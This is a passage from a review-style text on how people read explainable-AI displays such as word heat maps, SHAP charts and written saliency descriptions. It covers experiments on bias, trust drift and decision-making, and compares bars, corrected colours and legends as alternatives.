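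In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images in a single session. The system's boxes were correct on 60% of the images overall, but this share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the system's box that the participant's final box covered.

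The order made a difference only for wrong boxes on images where the face was hard to find. Agreement with these boxes was 0.19 when the system improved and 0.24 when it got worse or stayed the same. Even someone who placed every box perfectly would score about 0.125, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by 25% and half did not overlap it at all. On easy images, all three groups came close to that, scoring 0.13 to 0.15.

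Pesenti and colleagues interpret the difference on hard images as a small primacy effect, in which early mistakes make people more sceptical, but fatigue could also explain it. The group whose system improved saw six of the eight wrong boxes on hard images in the first half of the session, while the group whose system got worse saw six of them in the second half. Confirming a box takes less effort than moving it, so participants might have accepted more wrong boxes as they got tired, whatever their first impression of the system.

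The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 354 participants first worked with a system that was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images. They then heard that the system had been updated using people's feedback, and everyone saw the same 40 images in the same order, with 60% of the boxes correct. The earlier experience did not significantly affect agreement in this second session, which was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 in the three groups. Accuracy in placing the boxes averaged 0.78 in every group, though the groups differed very slightly in how much worse they did when the system's box was wrong.

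Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the announced update may have encouraged people to start afresh. A group that took the same break without being told about an update would show whether the announcement mattered. The researchers also point out that Nourani and colleagues' students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the system, so first impressions may matter more in that kind of task.

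### Drift without mistakes

Pesenti and colleagues found almost no order effects, which is compatible with the rising ratings on heat maps. Their experiments compared people who saw a system's mistakes at different times. In the heat-map studies, participants rated coloured words without learning whether the model had classified a sentence correctly, so they saw no known mistakes, early or late. The display index shows whether ratings change as people work through a series, even if everyone has had the same kind of start.

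Both results could occur in one experiment. Suppose two groups start with different maps, and both groups' ratings average 4.0 in the first third of the series and 4.3 in the last. The ratings have drifted by 0.3, but which maps a group saw first has made no difference.

Nobody has tested whether first impressions anchor people's ratings of coloured words. The existing data are poorly suited to testing this because the colours were random, so most people started with a similar mix. The average of 60 random scores usually falls within about 0.04 of 0.5, so hardly anyone will have seen mostly pale or mostly deep red maps at the start. An experiment could show some people mostly pale maps first and others mostly deep red ones, then show everyone the same maps.

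*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports a closer parallel to the display-index effect. In an extended version of the face-detection experiment, 107 people estimated the system's accuracy after each of three rounds. The accuracy was always 80%, but their estimates fell over the rounds (F = 11.88, p < 0.001). A second experiment used the same design with a classifier that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. Accuracy was again constant, but the estimates rose.

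Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because mistakes are clearer in one task than in the other. It is easy to tell whether a box contains a face, but people can disagree about which words best identify a topic. People's judgements drifted in opposite directions in the two tasks, although the system's accuracy stayed the same. The rise in the English and German ratings may therefore not carry over to other kinds of explanation.

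## Do these biases affect decisions made with explanations?

A shifted rating does no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose an auditor investigates every word that they rate 5 or higher, and a word's length adds 0.3 to its value on the hidden scale. With the cut points from the English review study, this raises the chance that the auditor investigates a word at 5.0 from 46% to 54%. If the auditor investigates by deleting the word and checking the output, the bias leads to eight extra checks per hundred such words. If the auditor instead rejects the model without checking, the same shift could do much more harm. For a word at 9.0, the chance rises only from 97.9% to 98.4%.

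None of the five data collections asked participants to make a decision. The studies below show how people use explanations when making decisions and how often they ignore them. However, most of these studies did not use text, and none links a word's length, sentiment or neighbours to an error in a real decision.

### Fifty-three biases

*How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on cognitive biases and explainable AI (XAI). The reviewers searched several databases by keyword and followed PRISMA, a standard checklist for systematic reviews. From 285 papers, they kept 37 that reveal such biases. These date from 2008 onwards, according to a summary with the same title (Brand, 2023). The reviewers identified 53 biases, including automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily.

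Bertrand and colleagues distinguish four ways in which biases and explanations interact. Biases affect how researchers design explanations and can distort the user studies that evaluate them. Explanations can make people's biases worse or reduce them. Brand mentions, as an example of reducing bias, that explanations can temper exaggerated expectations of an algorithm before people use it. The rating studies mainly concern the distortion of user studies, since a participant who prefers long words or sensible-looking highlights could make one explanation method seem better than another.

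The review shows where biases have been found, but gives little information about how often they cause mistakes. A paper that looked for a bias and found none would presumably not be among the 37. Since the 53 biases come from only 37 papers, many probably rest on one or two studies. Brand also reports that when a paper did not name a bias, the reviewers sometimes identified one themselves, using existing lists or general knowledge. Such labels can be doubtful. In the heat-map ratings, for example, a low rating for a red full stop could be classed as belief bias, anthropomorphic bias or reasonable doubt.

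According to Brand, Bertrand and colleagues often prefer the term "explanatory heuristics" because a mental shortcut need not lead to an error. Much more research is now available. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* describes a later review of 229 texts on experiments with human participants, which covers what cognitive processes researchers study and how.

### Data scientists and shuffled labels

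Data scientists have more reason than crowdworkers to care whether a model is good. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use charts that explain a model of tabular data. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, similar to the regression with which Schuff and colleagues analysed their ratings.

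The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with data that contained six deliberate flaws. For example, they had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four participants noticed anything odd about this, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Another looked at the jump and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six flaws, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

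Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. As in the random-score studies, the explanation no longer described the model. Participants read values from the false charts as accurately as from the real ones, which is unsurprising because the questions were about what the charts showed. But the two groups were also about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. One person who saw false charts worked out a story about education, marriage and income that made "actual sense".

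The false charts made participants less confident that the model was reasonable (F = 25.05, p < 0.001). However, they did not significantly change how ready participants thought the model was for deployment, which was the judgement closest to a decision. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness high, 14% were neutral and 18% rated it low.

Here, the shift should have carried over, because a nonsensical explanation is a good reason to hesitate. But the participants did not have to deploy anything, and some pointed to the model's good performance figures, which the false labels did not affect. Both models were right about 90% of the time on test data, so someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably deploy such a model regardless of the charts.

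The results also differ from what belief bias would predict for word heat maps, where readers discount a full stop highlighted in red. Many of these data scientists apparently found a way to make strange charts fit their beliefs, perhaps because it is easier to invent a reason why marriage predicts income than why a full stop predicts praise. The charts also came from well-known tools, which several participants in the first study said made them trust the charts.

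In the survey, more experienced data scientists were somewhat less inclined to accept the nonsensical explanations. Experience did not clearly help people read charts in a newer study of tabular data, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts for a model of passengers on the Titanic. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance with so few people and such varied scores. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to working style, as novices studied the charts thoroughly while experts skimmed them for what they needed to test their own hypotheses. Both groups were about equally confident, at around 6 out of 7.

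Most of the people in Kaur and colleagues' survey who considered the model ready relied on intuition from earlier projects more than on the charts. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) examines how people's intuitions about outcomes and features shape their reliance on AI. A heat map reader who feels sure that a hotel review is positive has an intuition about the outcome, which can lead them to reject the model's answer without looking at the colours. If they feel sure that a surname cannot matter, that is an intuition about a feature, and it affects their decision only if they look at the colours and take them seriously.

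### Predicting the AI or deciding with its help

People have to look at an explanation to rate a word or predict a model's answer, but they can ignore it when making their own decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used photographs of food to test whether this difference matters. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time.

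The AI's explanation was either four photographs of plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds could reveal a mistake. In one case, the photographs showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, but the actual plate held churros with chocolate. In another, the list contained avocados and bacon instead of apples and beets.

In the first experiment, 183 participants were told the plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations used both kinds, one in each half of the series.

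| Measure | Similar photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Participants' accuracy in the prediction task did not favor either explanation, so it gave no evidence that photographs would help people resist the AI's mistakes. People trusted and preferred the photographs in that task. In the decision task they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they made more mistakes with them when the AI was wrong. A designer who relied on participants' opinions in the decision task would therefore have chosen the worse explanation.

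The difference also doesn't show in overall accuracy in the decision task. If the AI was right on three quarters of the plates, the figures in the table average about 74% for photographs and 73% for lists. Participants with explanations scored 74% overall, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation and 46% for those without AI. The explanations therefore helped, but not enough for participants to beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

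The advantage of photographs was measured on few wrong recommendations, probably about three per person for each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They suspect that effort explains the pattern. Participants found the ingredient lists more demanding in the prediction task, and when they made their own decisions, they could avoid this effort by accepting the recommendation. Similarly, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes how developers assume that people will study an explanation analytically, but people often use quick mental shortcuts instead and may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

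With word heat maps, a biased rating need not lead to a worse decision. A reader who overrates long words when asked about them may not look at individual words when deciding whether to trust the model. A bias could even help by accident, for instance when a reader discounts a full stop that the map has wrongly highlighted. Conversely, a display that produces unbiased ratings might be so tiring to use that people ignore it.

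Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as participants in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them think harder. Asking people how they reason with explanations can change how they reason, which makes that reasoning difficult to study.

### How people turn scores into answers

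Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) dealt with this difficulty in *CoAX* by combining two studies. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers from tables of five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. They then turned the strategies they heard into a computer model of human reasoning, also named CoAX, and compared it with the answers of 335 people who worked without thinking aloud.

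Participants saw no explanation, importance scores without a direction, or signed scores that showed which of two labels each attribute supported. A word heat map in a single colour corresponds to the importance scores. The students used these in several ways:

- Some looked at the most important attributes and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some guessed the direction of each score from experience and added the scores up.
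- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the attributes' values, which is a mistake because the same score can support either label.
- Some gave up on the explanation and relied on a few attributes that they believed mattered in general.

With signed scores, all the students added up the evidence for each label, often looking only at the longest bars. CoAX models the probability of choosing the first label as 1/(1 + e^(−ζA)), where A is the sum of the signed scores and ζ is the person's sensitivity to them. With ζ = 3, the probability is 57% when the scores sum to 0.1 and 92% when they sum to 0.8.

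For strategies that rely on memory, each remembered case counts more if it is similar and recent:

weight = exp(−α × distance) / √(time since the person saw it)

Here α is the person's sensitivity to differences between cases. The probability of choosing a label is the total weight of the remembered cases with that label, divided by the weight of all remembered cases. Suppose α is 5 and someone remembers two wines. The first type of wine is at a distance of 0.2 and was seen one unit of time ago, so its weight is 0.37. The second type is at a distance of 0.1 but was seen four units ago, so its weight is only 0.30. The person chooses the first type with a probability of 0.37/0.67, or 55%, because they saw the less similar wine more recently. In CoAX, people can also forget a case completely once its weight in memory falls too low.

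Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. Their measures included the probability each model gave to the answers people chose, and the BIC, which also penalises a model for every setting that researchers can adjust. A lower BIC is better.

| What participants saw | Typical probability of the chosen answer: CoAX | Best simpler model | BIC: CoAX | Best simpler model |
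|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 56% | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 68% | 55% | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed scores | 73% | 65% | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits people's answers more closely in all three cases. Its advantage is clearest for importance scores, where people use more varied strategies that a simpler model can miss. But with signed scores, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour model both have a better BIC, which penalises CoAX for its extra settings. The researchers also chose each person's strategy and settings from the same answers that CoAX then fitted, so the table does not show how well CoAX would predict someone new.

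CoAX estimates that people ignored the importance scores in 22–35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, even though their task was to predict the AI and the scores were on the screen. A distorted impression of the scores could not have affected those answers. The estimate depends on CoAX having listed the strategies people actually used, and for 14% of participants, none of the listed strategies fitted their answers better than random guessing did.

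Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an AI's output is not the same as making a better real-world decision. Someone deciding whether to follow the AI would also need an opinion about the right answer. In a text task, they would form one almost immediately, as González and colleagues' participants did when they read a question and a passage.

### Weights or rules

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same researchers, compares two ways to explain a model, again using tables. With weights, people multiply each attribute by a given number and add up the results. With rules, they follow a decision tree, with branches such as whether a wine has more than 11% alcohol. Unlike the scores in a heat map, both the weights and the rules stay the same from case to case.

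After interviewing 24 students, the researchers tested 340 people on wines and mushrooms with six attributes each. Participants first predicted the AI's answer in 40 cases. In another 40, they tried to change its answer by altering one attribute. Depending on the participant, the explanations used weights, rules or a mixture, and they were visible in only part of the trials.

Whether rules or weights helped people more depended on the data, the task and whether people could still see the explanation. For mushrooms, people who could see the rules predicted 78.7% of the AI's answers, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wines, once the explanation had disappeared, people who had seen the weights predicted 72.3%, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the rules. People seem to find rules easy to follow but hard to remember. Changing the AI's answer was harder than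 predicting it. With wines, people succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning weights and 26.8% after learning rules.

The researchers' new model of human reasoning, CoXAM, adds the cost of thinking. It assigns each strategy a value:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

The constant γ is how much accuracy a person would trade for each second saved. For wines, following the rules took an estimated 9.1 seconds and judging by the weights took 11.1. If γ is 0.01 per second, the two seconds saved are worth two percentage points of accuracy, so the rules are the better choice unless the weights are more than two points more accurate. In simulations of people who saw both explanations, CoXAM usually chose the rules for wines, although the weights were slightly more accurate.

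CoXAM fitted people's predictions of the AI more closely than either a nearest-neighbour model or models that applied the displayed rules or weights with occasional random errors. The only exception was again on BIC, where the simple rule-following model did better for mushrooms. Averaged over people, CoXAM's accuracy correlated strongly with participants' accuracy across 12 experimental conditions (r = 0.91). A model that always applies the rules can't explain why people do worse when the rules are no longer shown, because it doesn't simulate forgetting.

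CoXAM was also better at predicting which attribute people would change than choosing at random or in proportion to the attributes' SHAP importance. It estimates that people who had learned rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of these trials, which was quick but the least accurate strategy. If readers of heat maps also try to save time, many of their decisions will depend less on how they perceive each word than on whether they think another look is worth it.

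### When a small distortion could change the answer

CoAX and CoXAM start from the scores and leave out how people see them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest adding a stage for visual perception, and mention a rule from advertising research that attention grows with the square root of area. Applying this rule to words shows when a length bias would matter.

Suppose a heat map uses one colour for evidence that a review is positive and another for evidence that it is negative. "Fun" has a score of +0.5 and "terrible" has −0.4, and a reader adds them up to predict the model's answer. The sum is +0.1, so the correct prediction is "positive". But if the reader also weights each word by the square root of its number of letters, "fun" contributes 0.5 × √3 = 0.87 and "terrible" contributes −0.4 × √8 = −1.13, so the reader predicts "negative". If "fun" had a score of +0.8, it would contribute 1.39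 and the prediction would stay correct.

The ratings suggest a much weaker effect than the square-root rule does. Based on the ranges on the hidden scale in the English review study, length can shift a rating by at most about as much as a 0.08 difference in saliency score, not quite enough to reverse even the first example. Several distortions of the same word could add up to more, but they would matter mainly when the evidence is almost evenly balanced, and people find such cases hard anyway. One student in the CoXAM interviews, who could see the exact weights, said it was "hard to decide" when the total was close to zero.

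## Can a different display correct the reading?

If readers overrate a word by a predictable amount, a program could make its colour paler to compensate. Schuff and colleagues tried this in the integrated-gradients study and also tested bars in place of colours. The same participants also used the ordinary heat map, so the three displays are easy to compare.

### How the correction works

The correction uses the regression from the English review study. The regression predicts a word's perceived importance, u(s, x), on the hidden scale behind the ratings, given the word's saliency score s and its context x. The context covers all the other factors, such as the word's length, sentiment and place in the series. Predictions also depend on the participant and the sentence, so the researchers averaged them over all 7,500 combinations of 50 participants and 150 sentences.

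No rating is correct in itself, so the researchers chose a reference context, x_ref, and defined the bias as the difference from it:

b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

A positive b means readers will probably rate the word higher than they would rate the same colour in the reference context. The program then changes the colour until the word's predicted importance in its real context matches the importance predicted for the original score in the reference context.

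The algorithm can't adjust each word separately, because a new colour for one word can change the saliency ranks of the others. Instead, it goes through the sentence repeatedly, moving each word's score slightly up or down in turn. The steps get smaller with each round, and with 100 rounds they are a quarter of their original size by the 51st.

In an invented example, "superb" has a score of 0.60 and "tea" has 0.58. Predicted importance starts at ten times the score. "Superb" gains 0.4 because it is long and positive, "tea" loses 0.3 because it is short, and the word with the stronger colour gains 0.2. The reference context adds nothing, so the targets are 6.0 for "superb" and 5.8 for "tea".

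- "Superb" starts at 6.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 6.6, a bias of +0.6. Lowering its score to 0.56 gives 5.6 + 0.4 = 6.0, because it no longer has the stronger colour.
- "Tea" started with a bias of −0.3, but it now has the stronger colour. Its predicted importance is 5.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 5.7, so the bias is only −0.1, and a score of 0.59 removes it.

If the program had calculated the correction for "tea" at the start, it would have raised the score to 0.61. After the change to "superb", readers would then have overrated "tea" by 0.2.

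In Schuff and colleagues' published examples, the correction removes between 76% and 100% of the predicted bias. But these percentages come from the same regression that produced the correction, so only ratings from new readers can show whether it works.

### An unusual reference word

The researchers wanted a neutral reference because an extreme one would require large changes to most colours. They generated 10,001 random contexts within the range of values in their data. For each context, they predicted the importance of a word with a score of 0.5, then chose the context with the median prediction.

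The result describes a word of 24.6 letters with strongly negative sentiment, near the start of a sentence of 4.1 words. The researchers point out that the fractions don't matter, because the reference is only a baseline. The length is a bigger problem, because they had excluded all words of 20 or more characters from the analysis, so the regression had no ratings of words that long. They sampled lengths of up to 37 letters, so nearly half of the random contexts probably had the same problem.

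The reference's values are also inconsistent with each other. Its saliency rank divided by sentence length is 0.11, but even the top-ranked word in a sentence of 4.1 words would have a value of 1/4.1, or 0.24.

An error in the reference may be fairly harmless if it is the same for every score, because it would make whole maps too red or too pale. But in this regression, the effect of length depends on the score, so the error could be larger for pale words than for red ones and distort the differences between them. Choosing the median from words that occurred in the study would have avoided these problems.

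### Why bars might help

A bar display, which requires no predictions about readers, puts a bar of the same width above every word, so a long word gets no more red than a short one with the same score. The top and bottom of the drawing area mark scores of 1 and 0. Schuff and colleagues expected these fixed end points to make readers compare words with each other less.

### What happened to the ratings

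These are the test results for the three displays:

| Factor | Ordinary heat map | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.38 | p = 0.021 |
| Display index | p = 0.26 | p = 0.025 | p = 0.64 |
| Saliency rank | p = 0.0002 | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
| Word frequency | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
| Sentence length | p = 0.23 | p = 0.90 | p < 0.0001 |
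| Sentiment | p = 0.063 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.002 |
| Capitalisation | p = 0.43 | p = 0.45 | p = 0.025 |
| Word position | p = 0.98 | p = 0.017 | p = 0.96 |

Showing importance as bars removed the effect of word length. The estimated curve of ratings against length was almost perfectly flat, although the same people had shown a clear length effect on the ordinary heat map. With corrected colours, length still affected the ratings, but the curve had a different shape. Schuff and colleagues consider this distortion as bad as the original.

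They count the flat curve for display index, which shows no drift over the series, as a success for the correction. But the ordinary heat map had no significant drift in this study either, so the correction may have had little drift to remove. The fixed order of the sentences also made the test weak.

Neither display removed the effect of saliency rank, and the test statistic was higher for bars (F = 6.6) than for the ordinary heat map (F = 2.1). This surprised the researchers, who had expected the bars' fixed end points to help. Side-by-side bars are very easy to compare, so readers may compare them even when they can see the top and bottom of the scale.

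Corrected colours also produced significant effects of sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation, which the ordinary heat map had not. This is probably because the researchers had fitted the correction to other people, who saw random colours. Those people gave lower ratings to words in long sentences, so the correction made such words redder. The new participants showed no clear sign of rating these words lower, so the extra red would have made their ratings too high.

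Bars also lowered ratings overall, by 0.60 on the hidden scale, while corrected colours raised them by 1.11. A word with an expected value of 3.0 on the ordinary heat map has a 34% chance of being rated 5 or higher. That chance falls to 22% with bars and rises to 61% with corrected colours. Schuff and colleagues do not regard higher or lower ratings as better, but an auditor who investigates every word rated 5 or higher would check far more words with corrected colours than with bars.

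The reference context may explain part of the increase. It belongs to about the 130th example in the series, when ratings in the English review study were already high, so the correction has to strengthen the colours of most earlier examples to match.

### When colours stop showing the scores

A corrected map no longer shows the original scores. In the invented example, "superb" had the higher score but "tea" ends up redder, so a careful reader who trusts the colours would get the order wrong.

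A word can also change shade during the series even though its score stays the same. If an auditor saves the 130th map and sends it to a colleague who has never seen one, the colours will be wrong for the colleague. A colour legend would not help, because a shade no longer stands for a fixed score. The program could display the original score when a reader points at a word, but some of the numbers would not match the colours.

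Correcting for readers' beliefs raises a further problem, because their doubts may be justified. Highlighting a full stop in a deeper red, for example, would push readers to accept a score they may have good reason to question.

### A correction for each reader

Schuff and colleagues suspect that belief biases, such as the effect of sentiment, differ more between people than visual biases do. If so, a single correction for everyone would help some readers and harm others. Suppose half of all readers overrate emotional words by 0.6 on the hidden scale and the other half don't overrate them at all. If a program makes emotional words paler to offset the average bias of 0.3, the first half will still overrate them by 0.3 and the second half will underrate them by 0.3. The average size of the error stays at 0.3.

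The researchers suggest estimating each person's habits while they use the maps, but this could take a long time. A single rating is unreliable because the random variation on the hidden scale has a standard deviation of about 1.8. To measure the gap between one person's ratings of emotional and neutral words with a standard error of 0.3, a program would need roughly 73 ratings of each kind of word. That is about as many ratings as each participant gave in the whole English review study. A program could start from the average reader and adjust gradually, but the most unusual readers would then wait longest for a suitable correction.

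### Do bars help people understand the model?

Bars may remove the length effect without teaching readers more about the model. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested this with a simple classifier that adds up positive and negative scores for the words in a review. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples with a heat map, bars or no explanation, and then predicted the classifier's output for new sentences. Some could also enter their own sentences to see how the classifier responded.

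The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many predictions were correct (p = 0.24). With only 25 people in each version of the experiment, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. But participants with heat maps felt better able to predict the classifier (p = 0.01) and trusted it less (p = 0.005) than those with bars, even though both displays showed the same information.

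Schuff, Adel and Vu suggest that people underestimate scores shown as bars. In other charts, people tend to judge values inside a bar as more likely than values equally far above its top. If something similar happens with word scores, it might also explain why bars lowered the ratings in the integrated-gradients study. The researchers recommend filling the space above each bar with a second colour, which has reduced this bias in other charts, but they did not test this with word scores.

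Bars can also be unpleasant to use. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 article abstracts by type of study. The program showed its attention weights as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as bars under the words. For systematic reviews, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. On a workload questionnaire, they also reported more frustration (49 compared with 30) and effort (56 compared with 42) with bars.

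Five people are too few to settle the matter, and an abstract has many more words than the short reviews that Schuff and colleagues used. The experts' preference also doesn't show that they read the bars less accurately. A possible compromise is a small coloured square of fixed size above each word, which would keep the familiar colours but remove the extra red from long words. Testing it would also help show whether bars removed the length effect because they were equally wide or for some other reason.

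### Highlighting phrases and sentences

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* does not test an alternative to word-by-word colours, so it is unknown whether colouring whole phrases would reduce the biases or just shift them from words to phrases.

Explanations that name larger units, such as sentences, may also make a model's answers easier to predict. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned attribution scores into short statements about which parts of a passage a language model had relied on to answer a question. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word changed it by about one point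 or less.

These results suggest that single words often give too little context to be useful. But the predictor was a language model, so the results can't show whether larger highlights would help people or distort their judgement less.

### Putting the map into words

A written description avoids coloured boxes. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with two kinds of description. For one, they filled fixed sentence templates with the highest-scoring words or passages. For the other, they gave GPT-3.5 the text with a score after each word and asked it to explain the scores.

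Ten people with a background in computational linguistics used the explanations to guess how a classifier had labelled film reviews and news articles. They also rated how easy each explanation was to understand, from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Film reviews: correct guesses | Film reviews: ease | News: correct guesses | News: ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 91% | 4.35 | 80% | 5.02 |
| Template | 88% | 4.67 | 80% | 4.90 |
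| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 5.88 | 78% | 5.77 |

Participants found the GPT-3.5 descriptions easiest to understand, but these descriptions improved their guesses only for film reviews. Even that gain may be partly due to hints, because the researchers removed the classifier's label and close synonyms from the descriptions but left remarks, such as one about positive emotions, that could still reveal the answer.

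The descriptions also contained errors, including one that changed "good premise" to "bad premise". For film reviews, GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of cases, and the label "negative sentiment" often caused confusion. GPT-3.5 also focused less on high-scoring words that seem unimportant, such as function words. A description may therefore leave out a high-scoring "the" that a heat map would show in red. The effect would be the same as if belief bias had led the reader to dismiss the word, but the reader would have no chance to notice it.

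Templates can't invent words or scores, but they still leave some out. Feldhus and colleagues measure how much of a map a description covers by adding up the absolute scores of the words it mentions and dividing by the total for the text. If four words have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, a description that mentions only the first two covers 1.2/1.6, or 75%. Readers can't tell from the description whether the other 25% comes from one word or many.

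The researchers did not test whether descriptions reduce the biases that Schuff and colleagues found. Without coloured boxes, word length should matter less, but people could still give more weight to emotional words. The order in which a description mentions words might also affect readers' judgement.

Descriptions that use readers' own ideas may be even more persuasive. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations using the same kinds of clues, such as a lack of personal experience or an implausible emotional tone. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, trust and persuasiveness.

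This is a good result if the aim is to help people think about reviews. But a detector might have relied on something no reader would consider, such as a punctuation mark. An explanation about personal experience would then confirm readers' beliefs and hide the real reason, and high trust ratings would not reveal the problem.

### Adding commentary to the map

Another approach keeps the heat map and adds a written explanation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* describes a tool that does this and also checks the explanation. A language model splits the explanation into claims, and a program compares the claims about numbers with the actual scores. If the program can't check a claim directly, the same language model judges whether it fits the data.

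Across three attribution methods, 181 of 204 claims passed, so about one in nine failed. A pass is also weaker evidence for the claims that the language model itself judged. The model might, for example, pass a plausible explanation of why a full stop mattered even if the scores show only that it mattered.

Eighteen computer science students tried the tool and rated the heat map's ease of use at a median of 3 out of 5, the lowest median in the study. They still answered at least 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, on average, at every level of experience. But no group used the heat maps without commentary, so the study can't show how much the text helped. It also didn't test whether commentary changes how people judge long words, emotional words or full stops.

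### Legends and practice

A simpler change, such as adding a colour legend, could reduce the drift in readers' ratings. It would probably do little about the effects of word length or sentiment, because a long red word would still have a larger box and "amazing" would still seem important. It may not stop readers from comparing words either, since the effect of saliency rank remained even when bars had visible end points.

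Legends can use numbers or labels. According to *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), bars allow accurate estimates but are hard to interpret without reference points, and labelled categories make them easier to judge. But labels lose detail. If "high" begins at 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels, while 0.51 and 1 get the same one.

A display could also print each word's score. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who used SHAP charts found explicit values useful but cared less about numbered axes. A printed 0.8 means the same under a short word as under a long one, though numbers under every word would make a long text tiring to read.

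Readers could practise by looking at a few dozen maps first, which would familiarise them with the colours but would not show them whether their assumptions about the model are right. To check those assumptions, they need to see how the model behaves. González and colleagues' participants learned to use highlights from integrated gradients by comparing them with the model's answers. Similarly, someone who deletes a full stop and sees the prediction change has a reason to take the full stop's colour seriously.

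Nobody has tested whether either kind of practice, a legend or printed scores would reduce the shifts that Schuff and colleagues measured.
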